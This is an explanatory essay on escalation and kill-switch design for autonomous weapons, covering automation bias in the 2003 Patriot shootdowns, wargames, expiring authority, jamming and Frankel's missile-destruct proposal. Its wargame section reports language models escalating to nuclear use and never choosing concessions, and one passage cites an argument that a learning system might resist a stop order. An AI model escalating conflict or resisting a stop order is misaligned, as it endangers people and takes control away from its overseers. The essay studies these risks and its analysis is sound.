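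Ammunition sets another limit. If A's 100 boats carry eight missiles each, they have 800 between them. With a product of 2.25 and each round lasting three seconds, A would run out about 24 seconds after the first shot. This would keep the fight from growing forever, but both sides might have lost most of their boats by then.

For the war to spread, somebody usually has to decide to widen it. A's boats cannot launch A's bombers unless A has linked the two by an automatic rule, and a president who learns that 60 boats have sunk can still decide not to escalate. *Preventing a flash war* argues that this decision might be human in name only. It describes hypothetical software that warns a commander of Russian tanks crossing into Poland or Chinese paratroopers heading for Taiwan, then offers a few options with only minutes to choose. Under that pressure, the commander may simply accept the software's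 recommendation.

There is some evidence for this worry. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites an experiment in which people who monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other indicators that were fully reliable. But the task was an experimental exercise, and a head of government deciding whether to go to war would probably have advisers who disagreed with the machine.

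Losing machines may also create less pressure to retaliate than losing people. Leys's scenario of the American aircraft that rams a Chinese drone relied on this idea, and the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested it in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He gave national-security professionals a crisis in which an opponent shot down either a drone or an aircraft with a crew. The players could choose restraint, and those who had lost only a drone retaliated less. The drones were remotely piloted, so the games tested how people respond to losing a machine, not how autonomous weapons react to each other.

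A real case is consistent with this. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump called off a strike on Iran at the last minute. He said the deaths it would cause were disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

The overall risk may still rise if, as in Leys's scenario, governments respond by sending more patrols. If crewed patrols led to 10 clashes a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of starting a wider war, the chance of at least one wider war in a year would be about 40 per cent. If machines cut the risk per clash to 1 per cent but raised the number of clashes to 30, that chance would fall to 26 per cent. With 60 clashes, it would be 45 per cent. Altmann and Sauer expected unmanned weapons to make governments more willing to use force, partly because no soldier's life is at stake.

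A war is also harder to end when each side is losing only boats, because the governments have less reason to take a chance on peace. If crewed ships were fighting in the strait and sailors were dying, continued fighting might be worth only 1 to each side instead of 2. With L = 0, A's threshold for switching off would then drop from 67 to 50 per cent.

### Does the technology cause the escalation?

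*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), by Michael Horowitz, is mainly about nuclear weapons. Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, worries about the pressure to delegate launch decisions in advance and about people's tendency to rely on snap judgements when they are short of time. But he also argues that armed forces want weapons that work and test them carefully, that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation, and that software could give people more time to think by detecting an attack sooner. He thinks there is not yet enough evidence for even a weak empirical claim about which effect will be stronger.

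Horowitz suggests that both sides of the debate may be right at different times. Early on, people trust a new technology too much. After some failures they may trust it too little, and with experience their expectations come closer to what it can do. The most dangerous period is when enthusiasm is high enough for armed forces to deploy a system that is still unreliable. He expects states that are sure they can retaliate to take fewer chances with AI, so he suggests that more vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, may find automation more tempting.

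The same reasoning can apply to the boats. If A could lose its whole fleet and still defend its coast, it has less need for rules that make its boats fire within a second. But A may learn less from experience than Horowitz's model implies. Over the years, A can learn how often its own boats mistake a glint for a rocket, but it can't learn how B's boats will respond to those mistakes until they respond. Even then, B can change its software the following week, and what A learned might no longer apply.

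In *Emerging Technology and Intra-War Escalation Risks*, a 2019 article about the Cold War, the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued that technology may be needed for escalation but is rarely enough to cause it. She argued that states often develop dangerous capabilities because they have already adopted a dangerous strategy. Applied to the strait, her argument would shift attention to why A and B chose to send their boats within 500 metres of each other and set them to fire so early, since governments could choose differently.

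Talmadge's argument is strongest on how a war widens and how the boats came to be there. It is weaker on what happens once the boats are in place, because the people in her Cold War cases had time to decide. Nobody escalated on purpose in the six-second exchange, but the outcome depended heavily on rules that people had written months before. Her argument implies that banning one type of boat would achieve little if both navies gave the next type the same orders.

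### What wargames and simulations have tested

The experiment closest to the boats is a wargame that RAND, an American research institute, published in 2020. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong and colleagues had human players work through a crisis in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. To show resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had. That signal would be risky in the strait, because a faster setting speeds up the loop when tension is highest.

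The RAND players could try to calm the crisis, but the report warned that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. In the table above, for example, A's boats had no rule for recognizing a B boat that was trying to back away. The game covered weapons as well as advisers, but people acted out the weapons' behavior, without any actual control software. It was also a single game, so it shows that unintended escalation is plausible but not how likely it is.

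Later experiments have mostly put large language models, AI that produces text, in the role of leaders or advisers. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, among them GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model chose the actions of all eight nations, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute. The models could choose peace talks or disarmament, and they sometimes acted peacefully, but most still escalated overall. Some arms races developed, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 or earlier. The models were also making national policy, which is a very different task from steering a boat.

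In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) pitted newer models against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

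Eight of the actions were concessions, from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but the mildest action any of them took was to return to the starting line, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Payne suggested that training might make models reluctant to concede, or that they might treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

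The scoring is a simpler explanation. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, and the rules did not reward a truce. But in the strait, both governments do best if both switch off. Payne's game gave the players little reason to want to stop, so it is a poor test of whether two sides that want to stop can do so.

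Under the same rules, a game could escalate or settle into a stalemate, depending on which models were playing. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing territory. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's highest action was typically a show of nuclear force, but with a deadline approaching it typically went beyond threatening an all-out nuclear strike. Payne cautioned that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not account for the whole change.

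Accidents played a large part. When a player took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with one up to three steps higher. Only the player affected knew that this was a mistake. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and in two of them an accident had raised GPT-5.2's lesser choice to the maximum. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* (2026), an online commentary, questioned how Payne had designed and interpreted this rule. One weakness is that the accidents only made actions more violent. Real equipment also fails in the other direction, as when a missile doesn't launch or an order to attack never arrives. Still, the rule captured something important for the boats, since the opponent saw an attack and couldn't tell that it was unintended.

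Payne acknowledged that his sample was small, and critics disputed what such games can show. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2026) argued that a game played entirely by language models can reveal how the models behave but is little guide to a nuclear crisis in which people remain in control. A comparison with human players would help, and Payne cites one by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

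A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), asked eight models to recommend what a state should do in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. It varied the state and the wording and asked each version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended no escalation most often, in 58 per cent of answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent.

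These models used the peaceful option far more than Payne's did, but the two studies tested different things. Jensen and colleagues offered a choice not to escalate, which gives up less than a concession, and no opponent responded to the model's move. Their study therefore could not produce a feedback loop and was not a replication of Payne's tournament, which does not yet seem to have been replicated. They did find that models answered inconsistently, which would matter in any such loop. When they asked a model the same escalation question five times, with the options in random order, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. An opponent trying to predict such a system from its behaviour in the last crisis could easily be wrong.

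A more direct test would run the control software of two fleets against each other and include a truce as a possible outcome. *Preventing a flash war* urged the Pentagon's AI office to simulate escalation and try out circuit breakers in this way. The office would have to guess at B's rules, but it could begin by setting A's boats against copies of themselves. If those fleets could not stop fighting, A would know that its rules needed to change before its boats met B's.

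## How can an autonomous weapon be stopped after launch?

A government can send its boats an order to stop. If the order does not reach a boat, the government has to rely on instructions and limits that its engineers built in before launch. Most weapons could combine several of these mechanisms, which fail in different ways.

### Abort commands

Operators usually send an abort command by radio or satellite, although some torpedoes trail a wire that carries commands. The Switchblade, a small American loitering munition, sends video to its operator, who can call off an attack after it has begun and choose another target. The Switchblade is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chooses its targets, but an operator could use the same kind of link to stop one.

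*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains where people can intervene in the Patriot, an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years, most recently at the US Army Research Laboratory. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot does not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort a missile already in flight.

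An abort command works only if it arrives before the weapon hits something. Suppose one of A's boats fires a missile at a ship 12 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile needs 40 seconds to get there. If A's officer takes 30 seconds to recognise a mistake and the order takes 5 to arrive, there are 5 seconds to spare. The missile also needs its own receiver, because otherwise A can recall only the boat.

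A stop command may not reach the weapon, because distance, damage, terrain or enemy jamming can break the radio link. Seawater blocks most radio signals, so a submerged vehicle may receive nothing until it comes near the surface. The weapon also has to confirm that it has obeyed. If a boat does not reply, it may have stopped and its reply been lost, it may have sunk, or it may still be searching for targets. The side that launched it does not know which, so it cannot honestly tell the other side that the boat has stopped.

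After a stop order reaches the weapon, the software still has to carry it out. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) argues, without experimental evidence, that a learning system might resist a stop order that conflicts with its objective.

### What happens when contact fails

A lost-link rule determines what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operators. It might return to base, wait for contact to resume, destroy itself or continue its mission. Engineers also have to decide how long contact must be lost before the rule applies. A brief fault can trigger the rule if the limit is 30 seconds, but a six-hour limit can leave a weapon fighting for hours after it loses contact.

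Returning to base preserves the weapon, but it requires fuel, working navigation and a safe route. Remotely piloted drones are commonly programmed to return, but this does not always work. In September 2009, American operators lost control of a Reaper drone over Afghanistan. It stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country, and an American fighter shot it down. In the strait, a returning boat might also pass close to B's ships. Its programmers would have to decide whether it may defend itself on the way, and B's officers would have to guess their decision.

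Waiting gives A time to repair the link, but the boat uses up fuel and is an easy target. The rule also has to specify what the boat does when the waiting time runs out. Self-destruction needs no further instruction, but A could lose many boats to it. If each boat has a 2 per cent chance each day of losing contact for long enough to trigger the rule, A would lose about 45 of its 100 boats in a month without B firing a shot.

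A navy therefore has a strong reason to let its boats continue. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) notes that one purpose of autonomy is to let a vehicle carry on when it has no reliable link to its controllers. The rule largely determines which side is harmed by a broken radio. A loses some of its fighting strength if the boats return or destroy themselves, while B may lose ships after the truce has begun if they continue.

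### Permissions and limits that run out

Expiring authority is permission to attack that lapses after a set time unless the owner renews it. Unlike an abort command, it stops the weapon even if no message arrives. Suppose A grants its boats six hours at a time and last renewed one boat's permission at 10 a.m. If a ceasefire begins at noon and A cannot reach the boat, A can still tell B that the boat will stop attacking by 4 p.m.

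In Leys's submersible scenario, a permission that lapsed after seven days would have saved the Chinese cruiser, but it would also have taken the submersibles out of the war after the first week. A shorter period stops strays sooner but makes the fleet more dependent on its radios. With a six-hour period, an eight-hour loss of communications would idle all of A's boats, perhaps during a battle. With a 24-hour period, the fleet would keep fighting through the same outage, but a stray could keep fighting for almost a day after a ceasefire.

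An autonomous weapon can be designed to stop after a set period unless its operator renews its authorization. This requires an accurate clock and software that treats a missing renewal as an order to stop. The adversary also has to believe what the operator says about the length of the period.

A simple time limit differs from expiring authority because A sets it before launch and doesn't extend it. An area limit confines attacks to a particular place. Users of Britain's Brimstone missile can set it to search for targets only in a chosen area, and it destroys itself if it finds none there. An area limit works only if the weapon can track its own position accurately. If a boat loses satellite navigation and its estimate of its position drifts by 1 kilometre an hour, it could be attacking 5 kilometres outside its area after five hours.

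An area limit still allows attacks inside the area, and a time limit alone does little to restrict where they may happen. A boat that travels at 40 knots can cover about 220 kilometres in three hours. B's ships would have trouble avoiding a boat that could be anywhere within that distance, but they could stay out of a marked area of sea until the boat's time limit expired.

### Weapons that disable themselves

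The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition that searches for enemy radar signals and dives at their source. If it finds no target, it destroys itself at the end of its flight. The later Israeli Harop has a video link that lets an operator call off an attack.

A weapon that neutralises itself, for instance by disabling its fuse, is safer for nearby ships, but somebody still has to collect the explosives. Some mines disable themselves in similar ways.

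A weapon can also stop because its battery is too low to power its sensors or fuse. This needs neither an order nor a working computer. But temperature, age and use all affect how long a battery lasts, so A could tell B only roughly when the weapon would stop. An empty fuel tank is a weaker guarantee, because a boat that can no longer move may still have enough battery power to detect a passing ship and fire a missile at it.

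These mechanisms sometimes fail too. If A has ten strays, each with a timer that works 95 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten timers work is only about 60 per cent. If each boat also has an independent backup that is equally reliable, the chance that all ten stop rises to about 98 per cent. A backup that used the same faulty clock as the timer would add much less.

| Mechanism | Does it need contact? | How fast does it act? | Can the owner undo it? |
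|---|---|---|---|
| Abort command | Yes | Seconds, if the link works | Yes, if the weapon survives |
| Lost-link rule: return or wait | No, silence triggers it | After the set silence, plus any journey home | Yes, once contact returns |
| Lost-link rule: self-destruct | No, silence triggers it | After the set silence | No |
| Lost-link rule: continue | No | It does not stop the weapon | Yes, once contact returns |
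| Expiring authority | Only for renewal | When the current period ends | Yes, by renewing permission |
| Area limit | No, but the weapon must know its position | When the weapon leaves the area | Yes, if A can send new limits |
| Time limit | No, but the weapon needs a clock | At the set time | Usually only after recovery |
| Self-destruction | Not if a timer triggers it | At once when triggered | No |
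| Self-neutralisation | Not if a timer triggers it | At once when triggered | Usually only by repair |
| Battery exhaustion | No | Hours to months, depending on the weapon | Yes, by recharging or replacing the battery |

A navy can send an abort command after an unforeseen ceasefire, but the command works only if the boat can receive it. A timer works without contact, but the navy has to set it before knowing when the war will end. To cover both cases, the navy needs a communications link for the boats it can reach and a time limit for those it cannot.

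### The Tornado shot down in 2003

A working switch helps only if somebody uses it. Late on 22 March 2003, two days into the American-led invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. Their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic challenge, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

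According to the inquiry, the crew launched the missile themselves after accepting the computer's classification, rather than simply failing to cancel a shot that the machine had started. Hawley blamed that year's Patriot accidents on the army's reliance on automatic mode, but Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, wrote that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. In either mode, a person could have prevented the launch.

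The crew had little information that could have changed their minds. The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because it covered many models from around the world, and the inquiry thought the army should have based it on the threat from Iraq. Because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, the crew could speak to headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture.

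The electronic challenge also failed, because of problems with both the battery and the aircraft. All coalition aircraft used a simple unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery could also send an encrypted challenge, but the Tornado's equipment for answering it had a fault, most likely a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning. The inquiry concluded that an encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement.

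US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that investigators found no negligence by the crew. The army had given the crew the authority to hold fire and a minute to decide, but very little reason to think they should.

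### Automation bias

Kahn and colleagues define automation bias as a person's tendency to rely too much on an automated system. People with an automated aid did this in the monitoring experiment that Horowitz cited. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado also followed an automated system, which had misidentified the aircraft.

The army had encouraged this trust. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study of how well the army had fitted the system to its operators, Hawley (2007) quoted a description of a culture of "trusting the system without question". Crews practised set routines more than judgement, and the army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Tests had already shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles, but the crews' training did not reflect this. Hawley therefore warned against blaming the operators too much, since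 they had largely done what the army taught them.

The system was also right most of the time. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, during which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. American batteries also fired on two friendly aircraft, the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Those two errors amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties, but 18 per cent of the 11 American engagements. Their share of engagements was high despite the low error rate because friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles.

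A crew might therefore see thousands of friendly aircraft pass safely before the computer made a serious mistake, and that mistake would look like the attack they were there to stop. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles, and the only supposed anti-radiation missile that an American battery fired at was the Tornado.

Long quiet periods make it harder to notice such a mistake. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argued that people who only monitor a machine are slower to detect a problem and regain control. In his view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode.

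Requiring human confirmation may not help if the requests are too frequent. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that often stopped and displayed unclear error messages, with an instruction to press P to proceed. Operators became so used to pressing P, sometimes dozens or hundreds of times a day, that one restarted the machine repeatedly during a real fault and gave a patient several overdoses. A supervisor of 100 boats who approves 200 harmless manoeuvres each day could develop the same habit.

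The Patriot evidence has limits. Hawley studied the accidents after they happened and was partly judging his own predictions, though he had set out his warnings about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. In the Tornado case, automation bias is also hard to separate from poor information. A more sceptical crew would still have seen a missile symbol and an aircraft that did not reply. They might have waited, but while believing that a missile could destroy their battery.

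Trusting the machine less does not necessarily solve the problem. The US Navy gave people a larger role in identifying targets for Aegis, a ship-based air-defence system much like the Patriot. In 1988, while fighting Iranian vessels, the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on human control, argues that people under time pressure often fail to weigh all the relevant information, and suggests that automation could in theory help them.

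### An extra switch and a second accident

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units started keeping their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target.

The extra switch did not prevent the loss of the F/A-18 and the death of its pilot on 2 April. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired immediately. The missile was heading for a target that did not exist, and its own seeker found the F/A-18.

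Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* gives a different account, citing a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation. The report found that the operator approved the computer's recommendation to fire without independently checking the information. The accounts differ on whether a person knowingly authorised the shot.

An army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and doubted that the crew knew for certain they had hit an aircraft. The crew believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile, so they had little reason to use an abort button.

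The US Air Force then forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another mistaken shot less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission. Hawley judged that the rule effectively took the Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles needed intercepting, so the rule's effect on missile defence remained unknown.

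The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, and the army later changed its training and procedures. Brookings reports that crews must now use manual mode against aircraft but typically use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. That rule protects an aircraft only if the computer recognises it as one. It would not have required manual mode for the Tornado in 2003, because the computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile.

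Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the Pentagon certify weapons before it awards contracts, so that officials know when a system is likely to fail. Certification might reveal problems earlier, but the army's tests had already revealed this one. Crews also need to know the test results and get enough practice with difficult cases to recognise a mistake.

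These accidents are a better guide to stopping a single attack than to recalling a whole fleet. A's government could take hours over an order to stop all 100 boats, and it would not need to identify a radar track first. Restarting them is much closer to the decision the Patriot crew faced. If the fleets are 500 metres apart and A's display shows B's boats charging at 40 knots, A's officer has about 24 seconds before they arrive. If the display is wrong and the officer trusts it, A breaks the truce. If A has only put its launchers on standby and left the boats' software in automatic mode, an order meant to ready the launchers could start the attack.

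## How does enemy interference change the design of kill switches?

Accidents break a boat's radio link equally often whatever the boat is programmed to do when it loses contact, but an enemy chooses when to interfere and takes that programming into account. If A's boats stop whenever they lose contact, B can remove them from a battle by jamming their radios. If the boats carry on, B gains much less from jamming, but A cannot recall them while the jamming lasts.

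Suppose A and B each have 100 boats, and B jams 40 of A's. If those boats stop, A has 60 left. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a simple model of combat in which a force's strength is proportional to the square of its size. In that model, B's 100 boats would destroy A's 60 and still have 80 left, because 100² − 60² = 80². Without the jamming, the two fleets would have fought to a draw.

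If the 40 jammed boats carry on, A keeps all 100 fighting, although those 40 cannot share information or receive new instructions. A therefore cannot call them off when it wants to stop. If each has a 5 per cent chance per day of finding and attacking one of B's vessels, the chance of at least one attack on the first day of a truce is about 87 per cent.

B could help by turning off its jammers so that A's order gets through, but that works only if jamming is what's blocking it. Leys expected a capable enemy to attack satellites, undersea cables and command networks early in a war, and those can't be repaired quickly. Damage that B did for good military reasons in the first week may therefore keep A's boats hunting B's ships in the fifth.

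A also has a reason to mislead B about the rule. During the war, A wants B to think that jammed boats carry on, so that B does not jam them. At the ceasefire, A wants B to believe that any boat out of contact has stopped. B has reason to doubt this even if it is true, because A would say it either way.

One way to resist interference is to build weapons that hardly need a communications link. Altmann and Sauer noted that weapons without one are better protected against disruption and hijacking. Leys described an American research programme called CODE, in which a group of drones would find and attack targets with one human operator nearby, or none directly in charge. He also cited the philosopher Michal Klincewicz, who argued that software able to cope with a battlefield would be so complex that it was bound to contain flaws that hackers could exploit. A commander might respond by cutting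 the weapon off from wireless communication, but that would block A's order to stop as well as any false order from B.

### Permission that lasts 30 minutes

Expiring authority is a compromise. Suppose A gives its boats permission to attack for 30 minutes and renews it every minute. B then has to jam a boat for about 30 minutes to disable it. When A wants to stop, it sends a stop order and ends the renewals. Boats that receive the order stop at once, and the others stop within 30 minutes.

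| Rule when contact fails | A's boats in the fight while B jams 40 | Boats still attacking after A orders a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 60 | None |
| Carry on | 100 | 40, until contact returns |
| Carry on for up to 30 minutes | 100 at first, then 60 | Up to 40, for 30 minutes at most |

If A made the permission last longer than 30 minutes, B would have to jam for longer to stop the boats, but a stray could keep attacking for longer too. A also needs to renew the permission often, because if it did so only every half hour, a boat that lost contact just before a renewal would stop almost immediately.

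The best length for a permission depends on how long interruptions usually last. Suppose they average 20 minutes and are equally likely to end in the next minute however long they have already lasted. A 10-minute permission would run out in about 61 per cent of interruptions, a 30-minute permission in 22 per cent and a 60-minute permission in 5 per cent. Extending the permission from 10 minutes to 30 saves A far more boats than extending it from 30 to 60, and the second extension lets strays fight for another half hour.

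Those figures assume that B does not know the rule. Once B learns that permissions last 30 minutes, it has a reason to jam for 35. Jamming for longer is harder for B, because the jammer has to keep transmitting, which gives A more time to find and attack it and may disrupt B's own radios. But A cannot base the length of permissions on last month's records and expect B to keep behaving the same way.

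A could also vary the length of its permissions, perhaps using 12 hours during a major battle and 30 minutes once talks begin. But boats that had already lost contact would not receive the change. To be sure that every stray boat stopped within 30 minutes of a noon ceasefire, A would have to start shortening permissions at midnight, when it might still be fighting.

### Always and never

Armed forces have faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, told a US Senate committee that an "always/never dilemma" is central to nuclear command. The weapons must always be available when the president orders their use, even after a devastating attack, or an enemy may think it can disarm the country by striking first. They must also never go off by accident or without authority, because a single detonation could start a much larger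 war.

Measures that help meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet. Letting junior commanders fire without further orders makes it harder for an enemy to paralyse the force by killing its leaders, but it also makes unauthorised use more likely. In an essay for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Giles David Arceneaux argued that states endanger strategic stability when they give lower-level commanders this power early in a crisis. Feaver thought the best balance depends on the technology and the international situation.

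Feaver distinguished a system that fails safe from one that "fails impotent", meaning that a fault leaves the country unable to respond. For the boats, the difference depends largely on why the link failed, which they may not be able to detect. A would be glad that all 40 boats had stopped if a storm had knocked out the radios, but the same stop would be a military disaster if B had jammed them an hour before an attack.

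The comparison is inexact because a mistaken attack by one boat would do far less harm than a nuclear explosion, so A can accept more risk on the "never" side. Nuclear weapons also start from the opposite default. Some American ones have electronic locks, called permissive action links, that keep them inert until somebody enters a code, whereas an autonomous boat that carries on after losing contact can attack without further orders. Expiring authority restores the nuclear default after 30 minutes.

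People within the military may defeat such a rule. Feaver described a "paradox of control" in which the more tightly senior leaders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to find workarounds, which their superiors may not know about or fully understand. A squadron commander who has lost boats because their permission expired might have a computer send the renewals automatically. The boats would still stop when jammed, but if that computer kept running after the government ordered a halt, any boat that had missed the stop order would go on receiving permission to attack.

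### The debate over destroying missiles in flight

The closest historical precedent is a long argument over whether the United States should be able to destroy its own nuclear missiles after launch. Test missiles already carried explosives that a safety officer could set off by radio if a missile flew off course. Strategic Air Command, which ran the air force's long-range nuclear weapons, refused to put the same device on operational missiles. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, an online article, quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser's explanation that the command feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in flight. It also quotes General Power's warning that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would give knowledgeable agents a way to turn the weapon into a dud.

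In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that if one of their nuclear weapons were involved in an accident, its owner would immediately make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Almost two decades later, the physicist Sherman Frankel noticed that the United States had built no way to do this once a missile was in the air. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) proposed a system that would detect a launch, alert the people authorized to order launches, and let them destroy the missile with a coded signal sent by satellite. Frankel calculated that the satellite's transmitter would need no more than 12 watts.

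Frankel thought the worry that an enemy might guess the code was the easiest to answer. The code would be a random string of 32 ones and zeros, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations. If the missile accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy guessing at random would have about a 1 in 43 million chance of success. The missile could also receive signals only at certain times, which its owner would change periodically.

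Theft was a harder problem. Frankel suggested replacing the codes regularly, storing them in separate places so that a spy could reach only some of them, and splitting a single code between several centres. If any three of five centres can assemble the code, an enemy would have to rob three to steal it or destroy three to prevent its use. If each centre has a 10 per cent chance of being robbed, and the robberies are independent, the chance of the code being stolen is just under 1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if one centre held the whole code. The same calculation applies to the chance of destruction.

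Frankel conceded that no method could eliminate the risk of espionage. He quoted McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, who had told him, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Frankel proposed a second code that would permanently turn off the destruct mechanism. In peacetime or a crisis, when an accidental launch was the main concern, the mechanism would stay active. Once the president had made an irreversible decision to attack, the command centre would send the second code, making any stolen destruct code useless.

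There were objections besides theft. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they disliked the idea because it would make the weapons more complex and less reliable, though they slightly preferred it to a lock that could stop them from firing at all. Frankel also discussed the worry that a president who could cancel an attack might be more willing to start one. He thought this unrealistic given the previous 40 years. But the worry seems stronger for boats than for nuclear missiles, because a government that trusts its recall button may send its boats closer to the enemy.

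In February 1990 Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, called for a review of the safeguards against unintended launches. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet ‘Fail-Safe Review’ to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990), the air force and navy both objected that destruct mechanisms would help an adversary neutralise an American strike. Nunn replied that a country trying to build a missile shield in space ought to be able to make a secure link to its own missiles. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who supported the review, thought only that it might be time to explore whether such a link was possible without compromising security.

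The Pentagon set up a review under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, and one of its study groups examined remote destruction. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes the parts that are no longer secret. The group considered five options, which it called passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source. The name "active enable" suggests a missile that could explode only if it received a further signal after launch, which would make it similar to expiring authority.

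As far as outsiders can tell, the review had much more effect on locks than on destruct devices. Besides destruct devices, it studied coded locks for nuclear weapons at sea, and there is good evidence that the US Navy had fitted them to its ballistic-missile submarines by 1996 or 1997. Little is public about what the review recommended on destruction after launch, but the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American advocacy group, wrote that missiles still could not be called back and carried no self-destruct mechanism.

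This outcome does not prove that the services were right about the codes. Frankel's design answered most of their technical objections, and the public record does not show why officials left the missiles as they were. But his final safeguard would not suit the boats. A nuclear attack involves one decision, after which the president may no longer need the destruct mechanism. A war at sea can last for weeks, and A needs its switch most on the last day. If A disabled the switch at the start of the war to protect it from spies, A could not use it at the ceasefire.

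Frankel could also assume that communications would probably be working, because he was mainly concerned with accidents outside an all-out war. Under attack, a stop command and an expiring permission have different weaknesses. If A's fleet obeys stop commands, B can defeat it by stealing the codes and sending a false command. Jamming would only block A's own stop order. If the fleet relies on expiring permissions, B can defeat it without codes by jamming it for long enough. Combining the two makes the boats safer in a truce but easier to defeat in a battle, because B can use either attack.

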